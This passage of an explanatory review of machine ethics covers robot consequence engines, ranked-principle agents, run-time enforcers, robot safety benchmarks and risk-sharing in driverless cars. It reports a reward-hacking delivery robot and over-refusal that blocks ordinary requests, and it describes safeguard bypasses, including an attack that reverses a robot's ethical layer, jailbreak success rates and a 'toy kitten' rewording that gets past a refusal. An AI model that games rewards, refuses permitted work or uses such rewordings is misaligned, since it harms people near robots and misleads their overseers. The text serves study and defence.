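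The experiment is good evidence that a robot's ability to predict can be used to cause harm, but weaker evidence that robots should be built without explicit ethics. A driverless car without an ethical layer may still predict where pedestrians will go and penalise routes that would hit them, and reversing that penalty could be just as dangerous. Vanderelst and Winfield argue that explicit ethics makes an attack much easier because a few rules then determine the robot's behaviour, but they did not compare attacks on machines with and without it.

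A separate safety mechanism can limit some of the damage. The robots' obstacle avoidance worked outside the ethical layer and remained active in all three versions. It could keep the aggressive robot from walking into the human, but it couldn't stop the robot from pointing to the wrong button.

### How far ahead to look

A robot with limited computing power has to choose between simulating many actions briefly and simulating a few for longer. The simulator in the 2014 trials ran about 600 times faster than real time, so each half-second cycle allowed 300 seconds of simulated time:

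number of actions × seconds ahead = 300

This allowed 30 actions to be simulated for 10 seconds each, or would have allowed five for a minute each. Simulating a whole day for a single action would have taken 144 seconds. Faster computers help, but realistic models of fires and crowds need far more computing than models of e-pucks on a flat floor. The situation also keeps changing during the calculation. A train at 108 km/h travels 300 metres in 10 seconds, which is the distance between two of its possible stopping places.

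A robot that looks only a short way ahead can end up in the wrong place. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rebuilt the consequence engine in a simulated five-by-five grid, mainly to verify it formally. The robot could not detect that the two humans were in danger until one of them moved. By then it had gone to a far corner, close to its goal, and sometimes the hole lay between it and the human who needed help, which made rescue impossible. Its first move had been reasonable given what it could detect.

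Looking further ahead makes the predictions less reliable. H travelled about 70 cm in 10 seconds, so a 10-degree error in its predicted direction would put it about 12 cm from its expected position. Over the same time, the same error would put a person walking at normal speed about 2.4 metres from their expected position. People also change direction when they notice a robot coming towards them, and a straight-line prediction does not account for this.

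The relevant consequences of a care robot's actions include a person's wellbeing and independence as well as her physical position. *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (2024) describes simulated care robots with different "characters", which set their priorities and their willingness to take risks. Robots that put the resident's wellbeing first tended to choose actions with higher wellbeing scores. This suggests the character settings work as intended, but only trials with real residents could show whether the scores match how people feel.

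Some harms also build up over many actions. Batzorig and colleagues point out that consequence engines evaluate single actions or short plans, not the whole course of a machine's behaviour. One more tablet reminder does almost no harm, so an engine that evaluates each reminder separately might approve 30 of them in a day. The engine could avoid this by counting earlier reminders, but that would require the memory that the 2014 engine lacked.

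## Ethical reasoning in software agents and groups of agents

A consequence engine reduces each option to a score, so it can be hard to tell why it chose one. A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a program that chooses among named plans on explicit grounds. Its beliefs are the information it holds, which may be wrong, its desires are its goals, and its intentions are the plans it has committed to. These terms are labels for stored data and don't imply that the program has a mind.

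A programmer writes the plans in advance, each with a trigger, a condition and a list of steps. For the care robot, the trigger might be tablet time, and the condition might be that the robot believes its owner is awake. The steps would be to approach her, remind her and wait for an answer. The agent repeats a short cycle:

1. It updates its beliefs from sensors and messages.
2. It collects the plans whose trigger matches a new event or goal.
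3. It drops the plans whose condition is false.
4. It picks one of the remaining plans and commits to it.
5. It carries out the next step of a plan it has committed to.

By default, belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents choose plans without considering ethics. An agent written in Jason, for example, takes the first suitable plan in its program. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) still uses a BDI agent for top-level decisions, partly because a model checker can examine the same code that will later run.

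### Ranking what a plan would break

In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) changed how the agent picks a plan so that it carries out the most ethical one available, "to the best of its beliefs". The method builds on a prototype for uncrewed civil aircraft, which they describe in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*.

The prototype assumes that the aircraft's ordinary plans are ethical and that engineers have checked them against the rules of the air. Ethical reasoning begins only when no ordinary plan applies, or when the agent has tried one and it isn't working. The agent then requests new routes from a separate planner. The planner labels each route with the principles it might break, and the agent compares the labels using an ethical policy, a ranked list of principles.

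The agent compares two plans by the principles each might break, starting with the gravest. Let *n*ᵣ(*p*) be the number of principles of rank *r* that plan *p* might break, where a higher rank means a graver breach. The agent prefers the plan with the smaller *n*ᵣ(*p*) at the highest rank where the two plans' numbers differ.

In one case, an aircraft is lining up for take-off when its brakes fail. A manned aircraft is crossing the runway ahead, and there are runway lights on both sides. A member of the airport staff has strayed onto the area to the right. The planner returns three routes:

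| Route | Principles at risk, with rank | Gravest rank |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | Do not damage own aircraft (1); do not hit airport hardware (2) | 2 |
| Turn right | Do not damage own aircraft (1); do not hit people (3) | 3 |
| Continue straight on | Do not hit a manned aircraft (4) | 4 |

Once the agent believes the brakes have failed, the conditions for its normal take-off plans no longer hold, so it requests these routes. It rejects going straight on, the only route with a rank 4 breach. It then rejects turning right because of the rank 3 breach, and turns left. An agent that only counted broken principles would have gone straight on, because that route breaks just one.

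The agent's choice depends heavily on the labels. The label for turning right already omits the runway lights, although they stand on both sides. If the planner also missed the person, turning right would seem to risk only the aircraft, and the agent would choose it. Dennis and colleagues wrote the planners' answers by hand for each scenario, so the planners in the prototype did not have to detect anything.

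The ranks are just as easy to get wrong. The program listing for this case gives more serious breaches lower numbers, while the text and the next listing give them higher numbers. An agent that followed the listing literally would drive at the manned aircraft and still pass a check that it obeyed its policy.

### Separate reasoners for separate concerns

A route planner can plausibly detect a risk of collision, but it is poorly suited to assessing privacy or dignity. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, therefore propose a governor with several parts. Each "evidential reasoner" assesses the available options for one concern, and an arbiter compares the reports and returns a decision. Simulation can provide evidence about safety, but it is less useful for determining whether an action overrides someone's wishes or how information might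 spread among family members and their health workers.

Some reasoners may need to ask questions before they report. Dennis and Fisher give the example of a robot in a smoker's home, which could confirm that the smoker knows the dangers of smoking and then let her smoke without interfering further.

In an invented case, the care robot's owner has a visitor and has forgotten her tablet. Three reasoners report on the robot's options:

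| Option | Safety | Privacy | Dignity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remind her aloud | No breach | Breach: the visitor hears | Breach |
| Vibrate her wristband | Breach: she may not notice | No breach | No breach |
| Message her daughter | No breach | Breach: the daughter finds out | Breach |

If safety ranks highest, the arbiter rejects the wristband even when there is only a 2% chance she won't notice it. Most people would try the wristband first and speak up later if it failed. The arbiter can't do this unless the reasoners also report how likely and how serious each breach is. Dennis and Fisher list both as open problems.

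A later simulation gave the reports numerical weights. A robot accompanied a person across a grid that contained radioactive cells. A safety reasoner and an autonomy reasoner each proposed an action with a score, and the arbiter multiplied the scores by adjustable weights and chose the action with the higher result. In runs of 200 steps, the person entered radioactive cells more often when autonomy had more weight. Increasing the safety weight made the robot crowd the person without reducing exposure, because the safety reasoner's warnings already scored high enough to win. The simulation treated the person as annoyed once the robot had stayed close for four steps in a row, which is a crude measure of autonomy. Even so, the runs showed that a high safety weight, which a cautious designer might have chosen, was a poor setting.

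### Many small breaches against one large one

Under a fixed ranking, no number of lower-ranked breaches can outweigh a single higher-ranked one. Dennis and colleagues also consider only whether a plan violates a principle, not how badly. Suppose the left turn in the brake case is blocked, the manned aircraft has almost cleared the runway, and the person on the right can't get away. Going straight might carry a 1% risk of a collision, while turning right would almost certainly kill someone. The agent would still turn right, because rank 3 is lower than rank 4.

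A similar objection applies to everyday harms. If a robot ranks frightening its owner as worse than annoying her, it may annoy her 50 times a day to avoid frightening her once.

Defenders of rankings can reasonably reply that a ranking is predictable and prevents a designer from justifying an injury by adding up thousands of small conveniences. Designers can also write likelihood and repetition into the principles. For example, "do not take more than a 1 in 1,000 risk of hitting a person" could rank above a principle about smaller risks, and "do not remind the user more than five times a day" could rank above "do not annoy the user".

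The ranking can also vary. In *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues propose that the context-dependent parts of an ethical encoding should change with the context. *Formal Raising* (2026) includes priorities that people can configure and explanations of how the system resolved a conflict.

These repairs answer much of the objection, but thresholds create abrupt changes. A risk of 0.99 in 1,000 falls under one principle and a risk of 1.01 in 1,000 under another. The ranking also becomes harder to understand as designers add more thresholds. A ranking with a few thresholds seems reasonable for rare emergencies with few options, but it is less convincing for a care robot that makes hundreds of minor choices a day.

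GenEth, a system by Anderson and Anderson, learns from ethicists' judgements of particular cases. It compares two actions by how much they differ on each ethical feature, and divides the possible combinations of differences into regions. Each region has a preferred action, so a large loss of privacy could outweigh a slight loss of safety in one region but not in another. Dennis and Fisher report that even a fairly simple robot case study needed 13 regions, which gives designers many chances to make mistakes.

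An agent that does not weigh harms against benefits can also let a trivial harm block a great benefit. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe a smart home that should evacuate people from a fire at night. They gave it the doctrine of double effect, which forbids using a bad effect as the means to a good one. Turning on the lights scored −1 for the resources used, and getting everyone to safety scored +10. People needed the lights to find their way out, so the bad effect counted as a means to the good one, and the home would not evacuate them.

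The total was +9, so a system that simply added the scores would have evacuated. At first the developers could not agree on how to repair the model. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of resources as a side effect of the lights being on, rather than as a means of escape. The example shows the risk of relying on stakeholders' approval, because the model looked sensible to the experts who wrote it.

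### Weighing arguments instead of ranking principles

*Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions* (Baldi, D'Asaro and colleagues, 2025) assigns weights to facts and leaves the principles unranked. A principle stands unless it is defeated by an argument, which combines principles with facts about the situation. By default, an argument is as strong as its weakest fact. The user sets an "inconsistency budget", and the program may ignore any attack on a principle if the attack's strength does not exceed this budget.

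Suppose the care robot's owner wants to keep the record of her tablets private. If she misses a dose, concern for her health is an argument for telling her daughter. A missed vitamin has a weight of 2 and a missed heart tablet a weight of 8. With a budget of 3, the program can ignore the argument about the vitamin and protect her privacy, but it cannot ignore the one about the heart tablet.

The program presents the possible solutions with the strength of the violation each involves, and the user decides how strong a violation she will accept. This is an advantage over a ranking when she has time to think, because families may settle the same conflict differently. In an aircraft without brakes, there is no time for the user to decide, so someone would have to set the maximum acceptable violation in advance.

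Weights don't automatically solve the problem of many small breaches. By default, the program compares the budget with the largest weight among the ignored attacks, not with their sum. Ten arguments about missed vitamins, each with a weight of 2, would therefore count as 2 and fit within the budget of 3. If the program added them, they would total 20. The general framework allows other ways of combining weights, but a designer has to notice that the default does not add them.

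### Agents that judge one another

A home or a power network may contain many agents from different makers. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) points out that there is then often more than one view of which acts are ethical. In 2016, Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier proposed a model that lets an agent judge its own conduct and that of other agents. The model separates a theory of the good, which covers the values and rules that make acts good or bad, from a theory of the right, which covers how to choose when those values conflict.

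Suppose several homes share a limited power supply, and a software agent manages each home's demand. During a shortage, home B's agent detects that home A is using twice its share. This is unfair by B's rules, so B's agent judges it to be wrong. If the agent learned that someone in home A depends on a dialysis machine, the same rules might lead to the opposite judgement. But this is medical information, which the household may not want to share with its neighbours' software. A cautious agent would ask for an explanation before cutting A off.

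Agent societies use norms to put ethical judgements into practice. A norm specifies what members must, may or must not do in given circumstances. A designer can write the norms in advance, an authority can issue them while the system runs, or the agents can agree on them.

The group can then make breaches impossible, for example with a device that caps each home's supply, or allow them and punish them with fines, a worse reputation or exclusion. Dennis and colleagues cite the philosopher Matteo Turilli's argument that machines are insensitive to punishment, so ethical concerns should constrain them before they act. This is true of programs that ignore penalties, but a program that weighs fines against gains will respond to a fine if the expected fine exceeds the gain. If overuse is worth 2 points and the group detects a quarter of cases, the fine must exceed 8 points.

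A cap makes sense for the limit that keeps the cables from overheating. Fines are more suitable for fair shares, because a home with a dialysis machine can exceed its share and appeal afterwards. However, fines are a weak deterrent for a household rich enough to ignore them.

### Sharing power fairly

Chaput and colleagues combined judging with learning in a simulated smart grid, a power network whose users and suppliers exchange data. Learning agents decided how to use and share energy. Separate judging agents, each with its own rules, evaluated these decisions, and the learners used the evaluations as feedback. The learners adapted to comply with the rules, including when the rules changed during the simulation. The same rules were used to train and assess the learners, so the results are evidence that learners can follow a judge's rules, but they don't establish that the grid's users would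 find the outcome fair.

A rule that looks fair each time it is applied can produce an unfair result over time. In an invented example, four homes share a supply, and one of them has to turn its heating down each evening. Each home's agent reports how much discomfort this would cause, and the home with the lowest figure is chosen. Homes A, B and C each report 3 points, and D, which is better insulated, reports 2. Choosing D causes the least discomfort on any one evening, but D has to turn its heating down every evening.

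The alternative is to keep a running total and choose the home whose total would be lowest after the cut. After 27 evenings, the results are:

| Rule | Cuts to A, B and C | Cuts to D | Discomfort for A, B and C | Discomfort for D | Total discomfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least discomfort tonight | 0 each | 27 | 0 each | 54 | 54 |
| Lowest running total | 6 each | 9 | 18 each | 18 | 72 |

Equal shares are worse by 18 points in total, but the gain in fairness still seems to justify them. Otherwise, D's household would be cold every evening because it had insulated its home, and no single evening's record would reveal the problem.

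### A central arbiter or negotiation

A central arbiter can keep the running totals and apply one rule to everyone, but it needs data from every home, which can be revealing. Loke (2019), in *Achieving Ethical Algorithmic Behaviour in the Internet-of-Things*, notes that even a connected light bulb could indicate when someone is at home. The arbiter also relies on the agents to report accurately. If A's agent claimed 6 points of discomfort instead of 3, A's share of the cuts would fall from 2 in 9 to 1 in 8.

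A central decision-maker can also become a bottleneck, as Waymo's remote staff did during the San Francisco blackout.

In a negotiation, the agents exchange offers instead. D's agent might accept extra cuts in return for cheaper electricity, and both sides could benefit without having to disclose their household routines. But a home with a large battery can wait for a better offer, while a home with a sick child may have to accept the first one, so the agreement reflects bargaining power more than need. Agents from different makers may also cooperate in ways nobody planned, and Loke lists "uncontrolled cooperation" among connected devices as an ethical concern.

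Agents can sometimes use outside help without sharing all their information. The aircraft agent, for instance, sends the planner its list of ethical concerns but keeps their ranking private. Homes could send an arbiter the number of cuts they have had without revealing who was at home or why they needed heat.

For the shared supply, a mixture of the two seems best. The arbiter would enforce the physical limit and a maximum number of cuts for each home, perhaps 10 in 27 evenings, and the agents could trade cuts within those limits. If the arbiter lost contact with the homes, the homes could fall back on a fixed rota, which requires no messages.

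## Enforcing rules at run time and on learned controllers

Unlike a BDI agent, a learned controller has no plans that engineers can read. One example is a neural network trained on sample data to turn camera images into movements. Its behaviour depends on millions of numbers, none of which corresponds to a rule, and tests cover only a sample of the situations it will meet.

One solution is to leave the controller as it is and add a run-time enforcer, a separate component that monitors the running system and blocks or replaces actions that break its rules. The enforcer only has to determine whether the next action is acceptable, not drive or cook, so it can be small enough for engineers to read and check. They can also retrain the controller without rewriting the enforcer.

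### The safety bag

Dependability engineers have long used a similar device called a safety bag. It is an independent monitor, usually on its own computer, built to a different specification from the main system. The main computer computes the commands, and the safety bag checks only whether they are safe. If a command is unsafe, the safety bag forces the system into a safe state. It does not block commands that are safe but bad in other ways, such as one that makes a train leave an hour late.

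Automatic train protection similarly brakes a train that goes too fast or runs past the point where it must stop, whether a person or an automated system is driving. Europe's Rail's *D8.3 Safety analysis for ATO functions* (2026) describes it as an independent technical system and counts it among the railway's existing barriers against failures in automated driving functions.

Train protection has two advantages that an ethical enforcer may lack. It relies on speed and distance, which are easy to measure, unlike distress and dignity. A stationary train is also usually safe, except in cases such as a fire in a tunnel.

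### Enforcing SLEEC rules on a care robot

*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* applies the idea to SLEEC rules. Its enforcer, SLEEC@run.time, works alongside the robot's own software in a loop:

1. **Monitor**: it reads the robot's sensors and turns the readings into the conditions that the rules use. For example, 26 °C or more becomes "too warm".
2. **Analyse**: it checks which rules apply.
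3. **Plan**: it works out the response those rules require.
4. **Execute**: it translates the response into tasks, which the robot carries out in place of whatever it had planned.

The rules are held in an abstract state machine, a formal model that gives the required response for each combination of conditions. Engineers can check the model for contradictions, such as orders to open and close the same door at once, and can upload a new version while the robot is working. A clinic could therefore change the rule for when the robot wakes patients without changing the software that moves its arms. The upload function needs strong protection against tampering.

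SLEEC@run.time is less independent than a safety bag because it uses the robot's own sensors and relies on the robot's software to carry out its commands.

### The exercise session

The developers tested the enforcer on an imagined humanoid robot in a rehabilitation centre, where it guides patients with diabetes through meals and exercise. One rule applies during training. If the patient is not exercising, the robot waits a minute and shows her the next exercise. The rule has three exceptions, and each counts only if the conditions of all the earlier ones hold:

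| Too few repetitions? | Already encouraged? | Physical problem from the exercise? | Robot's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes or no | Yes or no | Shows the next exercise after a minute |
| Yes | No | Yes or no | Encourages her |
| Yes | Yes | No | Asks on its screen how she wants to continue |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Tells her the session is suspended and alerts a nurse |

Suppose a patient hurts her knee on the last of ten repetitions. Because she has completed all ten, the robot waits a minute and shows her the next exercise. If she had stopped after six because of the pain, the robot would first have encouraged her to do the other four.

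The developers chose this order so that the robot would not interrupt a session when the patient merely lacked motivation. They leave severe physical problems to the robot's ordinary program. This partly justifies encouraging the patient who stopped early, but it doesn't help the one who finished with a sore knee. A separate rule for injuries would deal with both cases.

### What the review and the tests found

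The full set has nine rules. The developers interviewed four academic experts separately and asked whether each rule was correct and effective, and whether any were missing. The experts mostly approved of the rules and suggested clearer wording and some new ones. They disagreed about whether refusing to share a patient's data without her consent protects her autonomy or simply follows the law.

All four had published research on SLEEC-based methods, and all worked in areas related to computer science. No nurse, physiotherapist or patient took part, which is a serious gap. One rule from the interviews makes the robot encourage a patient who complains of tiredness, unless she prefers to exercise in silence. A nurse might have objected, because tiredness can be a sign of low blood sugar in someone with diabetes. The robot receives glucose data from the patient's smartwatch, but this rule doesn't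 use it.

In the main test, the developers generated 750 random combinations of conditions, and the enforcer's response matched the one the rules required every time. This is good evidence that the software follows the rules as written. The developers also present it as evidence that the enforcer upholds ethical principles, but the test can't establish that, because showing the patient with the sore knee her next exercise would have counted as a success.

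The response took 76.1 milliseconds on average and 104 at most, including Wi-Fi transmission between a small wheeled robot and a workstation. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers about 11 cm in the average time. This response time is fast enough for an exercise session, but a fast-moving robot arm would also need a quicker safety stop.

Evaluating the rules took only 1.7 milliseconds of that. For artificial rule sets, evaluation time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses. It stayed below about 300 milliseconds for sets of up to around 300 clauses, far more than the care robot's 23.

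The test software supplied the conditions directly, so these trials did not test whether a robot can tell that someone is hurt. The developers also demonstrated the exercise rule on ARI, a real humanoid robot, which showed an exercise and asked the user how to continue. The prototype on ARI does not yet support time limits, so it can't enforce the one-minute rest in that rule.

### Moral constraints inside the learner

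An enforcer corrects the controller from outside, but designers can also build moral constraints into the way a machine learns. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and learns which ones bring the most reward. If a delivery robot earns 10 points for a delivery and loses 5 for knocking someone over, it may learn to knock people over to complete deliveries, because it still gains 5 points.

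Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, avoids this by having a simulated robot reason about moral duties separately from its job. The robot carries a package across a narrow bridge. People walk on the bridge and sometimes fall into the river, where they drown unless the robot rescues them. The robot's reasoning unit contains rules that link facts to duties. A person in the water is a reason to attempt a rescue, and a person on the bridge is a reason not to push past. The unit can also rank the duties in case they conflict.

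Different components then implement the duties. A "shield" can enforce a ban by removing forbidden actions before the robot chooses one. A rescue takes a series of moves, so a neural network can learn how to carry it out.

The robot learns its moral rules from a "moral judge", which could be a group of stakeholders. If the robot ignores a drowning person, the judge tells it that it had a reason to help, and the reasoning unit adds the missing rule. In the first experiments, the robot learned its duties this way and acted on them. But the judge was itself a program with fixed rules, so the robot only had to recover rules that someone had already written. Human judges might contradict each other, or correct a behaviour once and accept it later.

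Ranking duties can also lead to alarming results. A robot that has learned to put rescue first might push someone off the bridge to reach a drowning person, and the person it pushes may drown too. Dargasz writes that this robot is arguably reasoning soundly. Like the aircraft agent's fixed ranking, the robot's ranking ignores how likely each outcome is, which Dargasz discusses as a problem for her approach.

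### A learned governor for a robot arm

The enforcer itself can be a learned model. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, trained a small language model on ETHICS, a dataset of short descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable acts. The model reads a description of the robot arm's task and estimates the probability *p* that it is unsafe. The governor then calculates a risk score:

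*R* = 0.6*p* + 0.2*U* + 0.2*V*

*U* is the model's uncertainty, which is 1 minus the larger of its two probabilities (safe and unsafe), and *V* is the variance of those probabilities. If *R* reaches a threshold, the arm moves to a safe pose instead of doing the task.

With only two classes, *p* determines both extra terms, *U* and *V*, and *R* always rises with *p*, so comparing *R* with a threshold gives the same decisions as comparing *p* with a suitably adjusted threshold. *V* is also largest when the model is most certain, so it partly offsets *U*.

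In tests, the model classified about 73% of descriptions correctly. It missed 419 of 1,285 unacceptable cases (about a third) and wrongly flagged 324 of 1,497 acceptable ones (about a fifth). During training, its errors on new examples grew while its errors on the training examples shrank, a sign that it was memorising the training examples. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut call the results consistent with a conservative safety filter, but such a filter would accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer dangers, and this model's miss rate was higher than its false-alarm rate.

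The governor also scores only the text, so "Hand her the cup" gets the same score whether the cup holds cold water or boiling tea. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut intend the governor to supplement physical safety controls, which would have to detect the hot liquid.

### Checking properties during training

*Formal Raising*, a proposal from October 2026, would build the checks into training instead of adding them afterwards. Designers write ethical properties that a program can check, rank them much as ranked plans do, and mark some as strict. The checker then compares possible actions. Its verdicts can become training examples, shape what the model learns to prefer, or remove bad options before the model acts. If two actions break the same properties, the checker reports a tie, and a human teacher can add the missing distinction.

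So far the proposal consists of a small C program and worked examples, such as lying to an attacker about where someone is. Nobody has trained a model with it. Like the aircraft agent, the checker relies on another component to label each action correctly.

A more basic problem is that the guarantee does not carry over to the trained model. A checker can prove that it will never choose a lie over an honest option that is otherwise equal. A neural network trained on the checker's examples learns a tendency to be honest, but it may still lie in an unfamiliar situation. *Formal Raising* acknowledges that it is hard to preserve the exact meaning of strict properties in a learning objective. Such training might reduce how often an enforcer has to step in, but a robot would still need one.

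### Robots driven by foundation models

Many new robots run on foundation models, large networks that developers train on broad data and then adapt to particular tasks. Typically, one model interprets the instruction and the scene and makes a plan. A second, called a vision-language-action model, turns each step of the plan into movement.

Some models can take rules in ordinary English. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) notes that roboticists said in 2009 that they couldn't build in Asimov's laws because "they are in English". It proposes robot "constitutions", lists of natural-language rules that people or programs can write. An automatic process then amends the rules to improve the model's agreement with ASIMOV, a benchmark of safety questions. The method is convenient, but it fits the rules to the answers marked correct in the benchmark. A constitution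 also provides no separate enforcement if the same model plans the action and interprets the rules.

Google DeepMind has extended its ASIMOV benchmark several times. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, which draws on injury reports from about 100 American hospitals. It tests whether models understand injuries described in text, obey a particular robot's physical limits when looking at an image, and notice danger as it develops in a video. According to *ARC* (2026), every major 2025 model tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, broke at least 30% of the constraints.

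In July 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) added ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether the planning model refuses unsafe requests from the movement model, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks for human help when unsure. *ARC* calls this benchmark necessary but insufficient, because it doesn't certify a whole system or determine what a given robot may do at a given site.

The newest version, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, appeared in November 2026 with the robot model Gemini Robotics 2.5. A jailbreak is an instruction worded to get around a model's rules. According to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026), Gemini 4 Argon, the language model that supervises the robot's decisions, resisted 99.5% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 82% for the earlier Gemini Robotics ER 2. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots* gives 98.8% and 73.5%, on 1,500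 prompts. Neither report explains why the figures differ. Both sets come from Google, and Infobae notes that nobody outside the company has verified them.

The improvement is large on either set of figures, but an attacker needs only one success. At 98.8%, 18 of the 1,500 prompts would still work. If each new attempt had an independent 1.2% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once.

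### Harmful and discriminatory instructions

A robot's refusal can depend on a single word. In *HELP* (2025), a study of household robots, the planning model refused to move a "kitten" because it could not handle living creatures. When the researchers changed the word to "toy kitten", the model made a plan. If the object was a toy all along, the refusal was a mistake, but the same rewording could get a real kitten past the check.

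Robocurve, a company that tests AI in physical settings, placed a baby doll next to a baguette and told a robot to stab the object that wasn't the bread. Robots also tried to put a can of flammable material on a hotplate. They exceeded the accepted level of risk in 27% of tests, according to Știrile ProTV's *Google își antrenează roboții cu inteligență artificială să nu rănească bebelușii*. A filter that looks for dangerous words might catch "stab" but would miss an order to put a can on a hotplate.

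Sometimes the words and the movement are both ordinary, and only the reason makes the task harmful. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) tests whether separate guard models flag everyday tasks, such as turning on a stove, when each is given an invented harmful reason.

Discrimination is harder still to detect, because each action may look like ordinary care. A robot bringing a patient water looks harmless, even if it has been ordered to serve patients of one religion last. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) includes discriminatory care as one of nine categories of harmful instruction to medical robots, with 30 scenarios in each. The researchers labelled every scenario with the American Medical Association principles it breaks. Only 14 of the 30 discrimination scenarios are labelled as breaking the principle of non-discrimination,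 which suggests that even people who set out to write discriminatory orders find them hard to classify. To detect the pattern, an enforcer would need a record of how the robot treated each patient, and might need to know each patient's religion.

Refusing is not always safe either. A robot could score perfectly on harmful instructions by refusing everything, including a request for heart tablets. Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiSafety*, argue that yes-or-no judgements don't adequately test whether a model understands hazards and makes safe decisions. Their benchmark has 1,092 tasks based on a single moment and 540 that unfold over time. The second kind is closer to what a care robot faces.

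### What an enforcer cannot repair

An enforcer can't correct errors in a robot's perception. When Robocurve deliberately blurred the camera images, the share of tests in which robots exceeded the accepted risk rose from 27% to 88%. An enforcer that relied on the same images could make the same mistakes.

Suppose a controller chooses a harmful action once in 1,000 decisions, and an enforcer misses one harmful action in 100. If their errors are independent, a harmful action gets through once in 100,000 decisions. But if half of the controller's errors come from a camera that both components use, and the enforcer misses all of those, one gets through about once in 2,000. A second camera would help if it failed for different reasons. A simpler sensor, such as a pressure pad that detects someone standing in the way, might also help.

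*LEASH* (2026), a safety layer for robots controlled by foundation models, has three gates that can work with almost any model. However, the planner and all three gates share one safety policy, so a hazard missing from the policy could pass through every gate.

Asking a human for help works only if the robot detects that its rules don't settle the case. For the patient who hurt her knee on the last repetition, a rule applied and gave a clear answer, so nothing prompted the robot to ask.

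Finally, enforcers often stop the robot as a fallback. Google DeepMind's planning model can bring a robot to a safe stop if someone comes too close, though the company warns in *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* that its models' ability to stop for people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Stopping makes sense for a robot that sorts parts in a factory, but a care robot helping a woman out of her chair has to be close to her, and if it freezes or lets go halfway, she may fall.

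Engineers can give the enforcer a fallback for each activity, such as lowering her back into the chair. The enforcer then has to detect which activity is under way and whether the chair is still behind her. It also has to control the arms well enough to lower her gently, so it is no longer small and simple enough for engineers to check easily.

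## Sharing risk among road users in automated driving

A run-time enforcer can block a dangerous manoeuvre, but a driverless car on a busy street can usually choose among several manoeuvres that no rule forbids. Each divides the risk differently among the car's passengers, cyclists and other drivers. Public debate about this choice has mostly started from the trolley problem, a thought experiment about a tram.

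### The trolley problem and the Moral Machine

In 1967 the philosopher Philippa Foot imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can steer onto a track with five workers on it or a track with one. Judith Jarvis Thomson later replaced the driver with a bystander at a switch, and added a case in which the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. According to *Enter Technico* (Hölzer, 2025), about 90% of people in one study found it permissible to throw the switch, and about 10% found it permissible to push the man. The trolley problem is how to explain this difference, since both acts kill one person to save five. Foot and Thomson were testing moral principles, not writing rules for vehicles. In 2008 Thomson gave up the view that the bystander may throw the switch.

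The Moral Machine, an online survey whose results appeared in 2018, collected 40 million responses from 233 countries and territories. In each scenario, a driverless car would kill one of two groups, and the respondent had to choose which. The groups differed in size, age, gender and social status, among other things. Respondents strongly preferred to save the larger group and also tended to favour the young and people of high status.

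The survey made people choose which of two groups to save. In a follow-up with fewer than 1,000 participants, Bigman and Gray added the option of treating both groups equally. The share who preferred to save people of high social status fell from 79.7% to 12.7%, and 61.1% chose equal treatment for people of different ages. A 2025 book by Paulo and Kirchmair reports that 81.6% still wanted to save the larger group. Hölzer checked the follow-up's supplementary data and thinks the book has the figures reversed, with 81.6% for equal treatment and 17.9% for the larger group. If he is right, even the survey's best-known finding, the preference for saving the larger group, depends heavily on forcing a choice.

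Engineers object to the tram scenarios because the driver in them knows where everyone is and what each choice will cause. Holstein, Dodig-Crnkovic and Pelliccione (2021) argue in *Steps Towards Real-world Ethics for Self-driving Cars* that a car can only estimate where people are, where they will go next and how badly a collision would hurt them. Hölzer adds that current systems can't reliably detect age, gender or social status, and can't always count the people in a group. A well-designed car should also slow down long before it has only two options left.

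An automated car has no default path, because its planning software actively computes every trajectory, including the one that goes straight on, as Geisslinger et al. point out in a 2021 paper on the ethics of risk. This makes it harder to excuse a crash by saying that the car simply did not intervene.

These objections are good reasons not to program a car from the Moral Machine's results, but they don't settle who bears the danger. Suppose a car overtakes a cyclist while a van approaches in the other lane. If the car leaves the cyclist 1.5 metres instead of 1, it passes half a metre closer to the van. Nobody is likely to die either way, but the car has moved some risk from one person to others, and a fleet may repeat the choice millions of times. *Autonomous driving new algorithm distributes risk fairly*, from the Institute for Ethics in AI (IEAI) in Munich, makes the same point about braking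 and following distance. Brookings' *The folly of trolleys* concludes that people should question the engineers who chose the car's objectives, instead of asking what the car owes to anyone.

### Putting risk into a route planner

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, built a planner that divides risk explicitly. They published it in the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023. For each person, they define risk as

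*R* = *p* × *H*

where *p* is the probability of a collision and *H* is the harm it would do, from 0 for none to 1 for the worst. A 2% chance of a collision with a harm of 0.5 is a risk of 0.01. No planner can reduce every risk to zero, because a car that accepted no risk would never move.

The planner repeats four steps:

1. It generates many possible trajectories, each a path with a speed at every point, and estimates the risk of each one to every road user it has detected.
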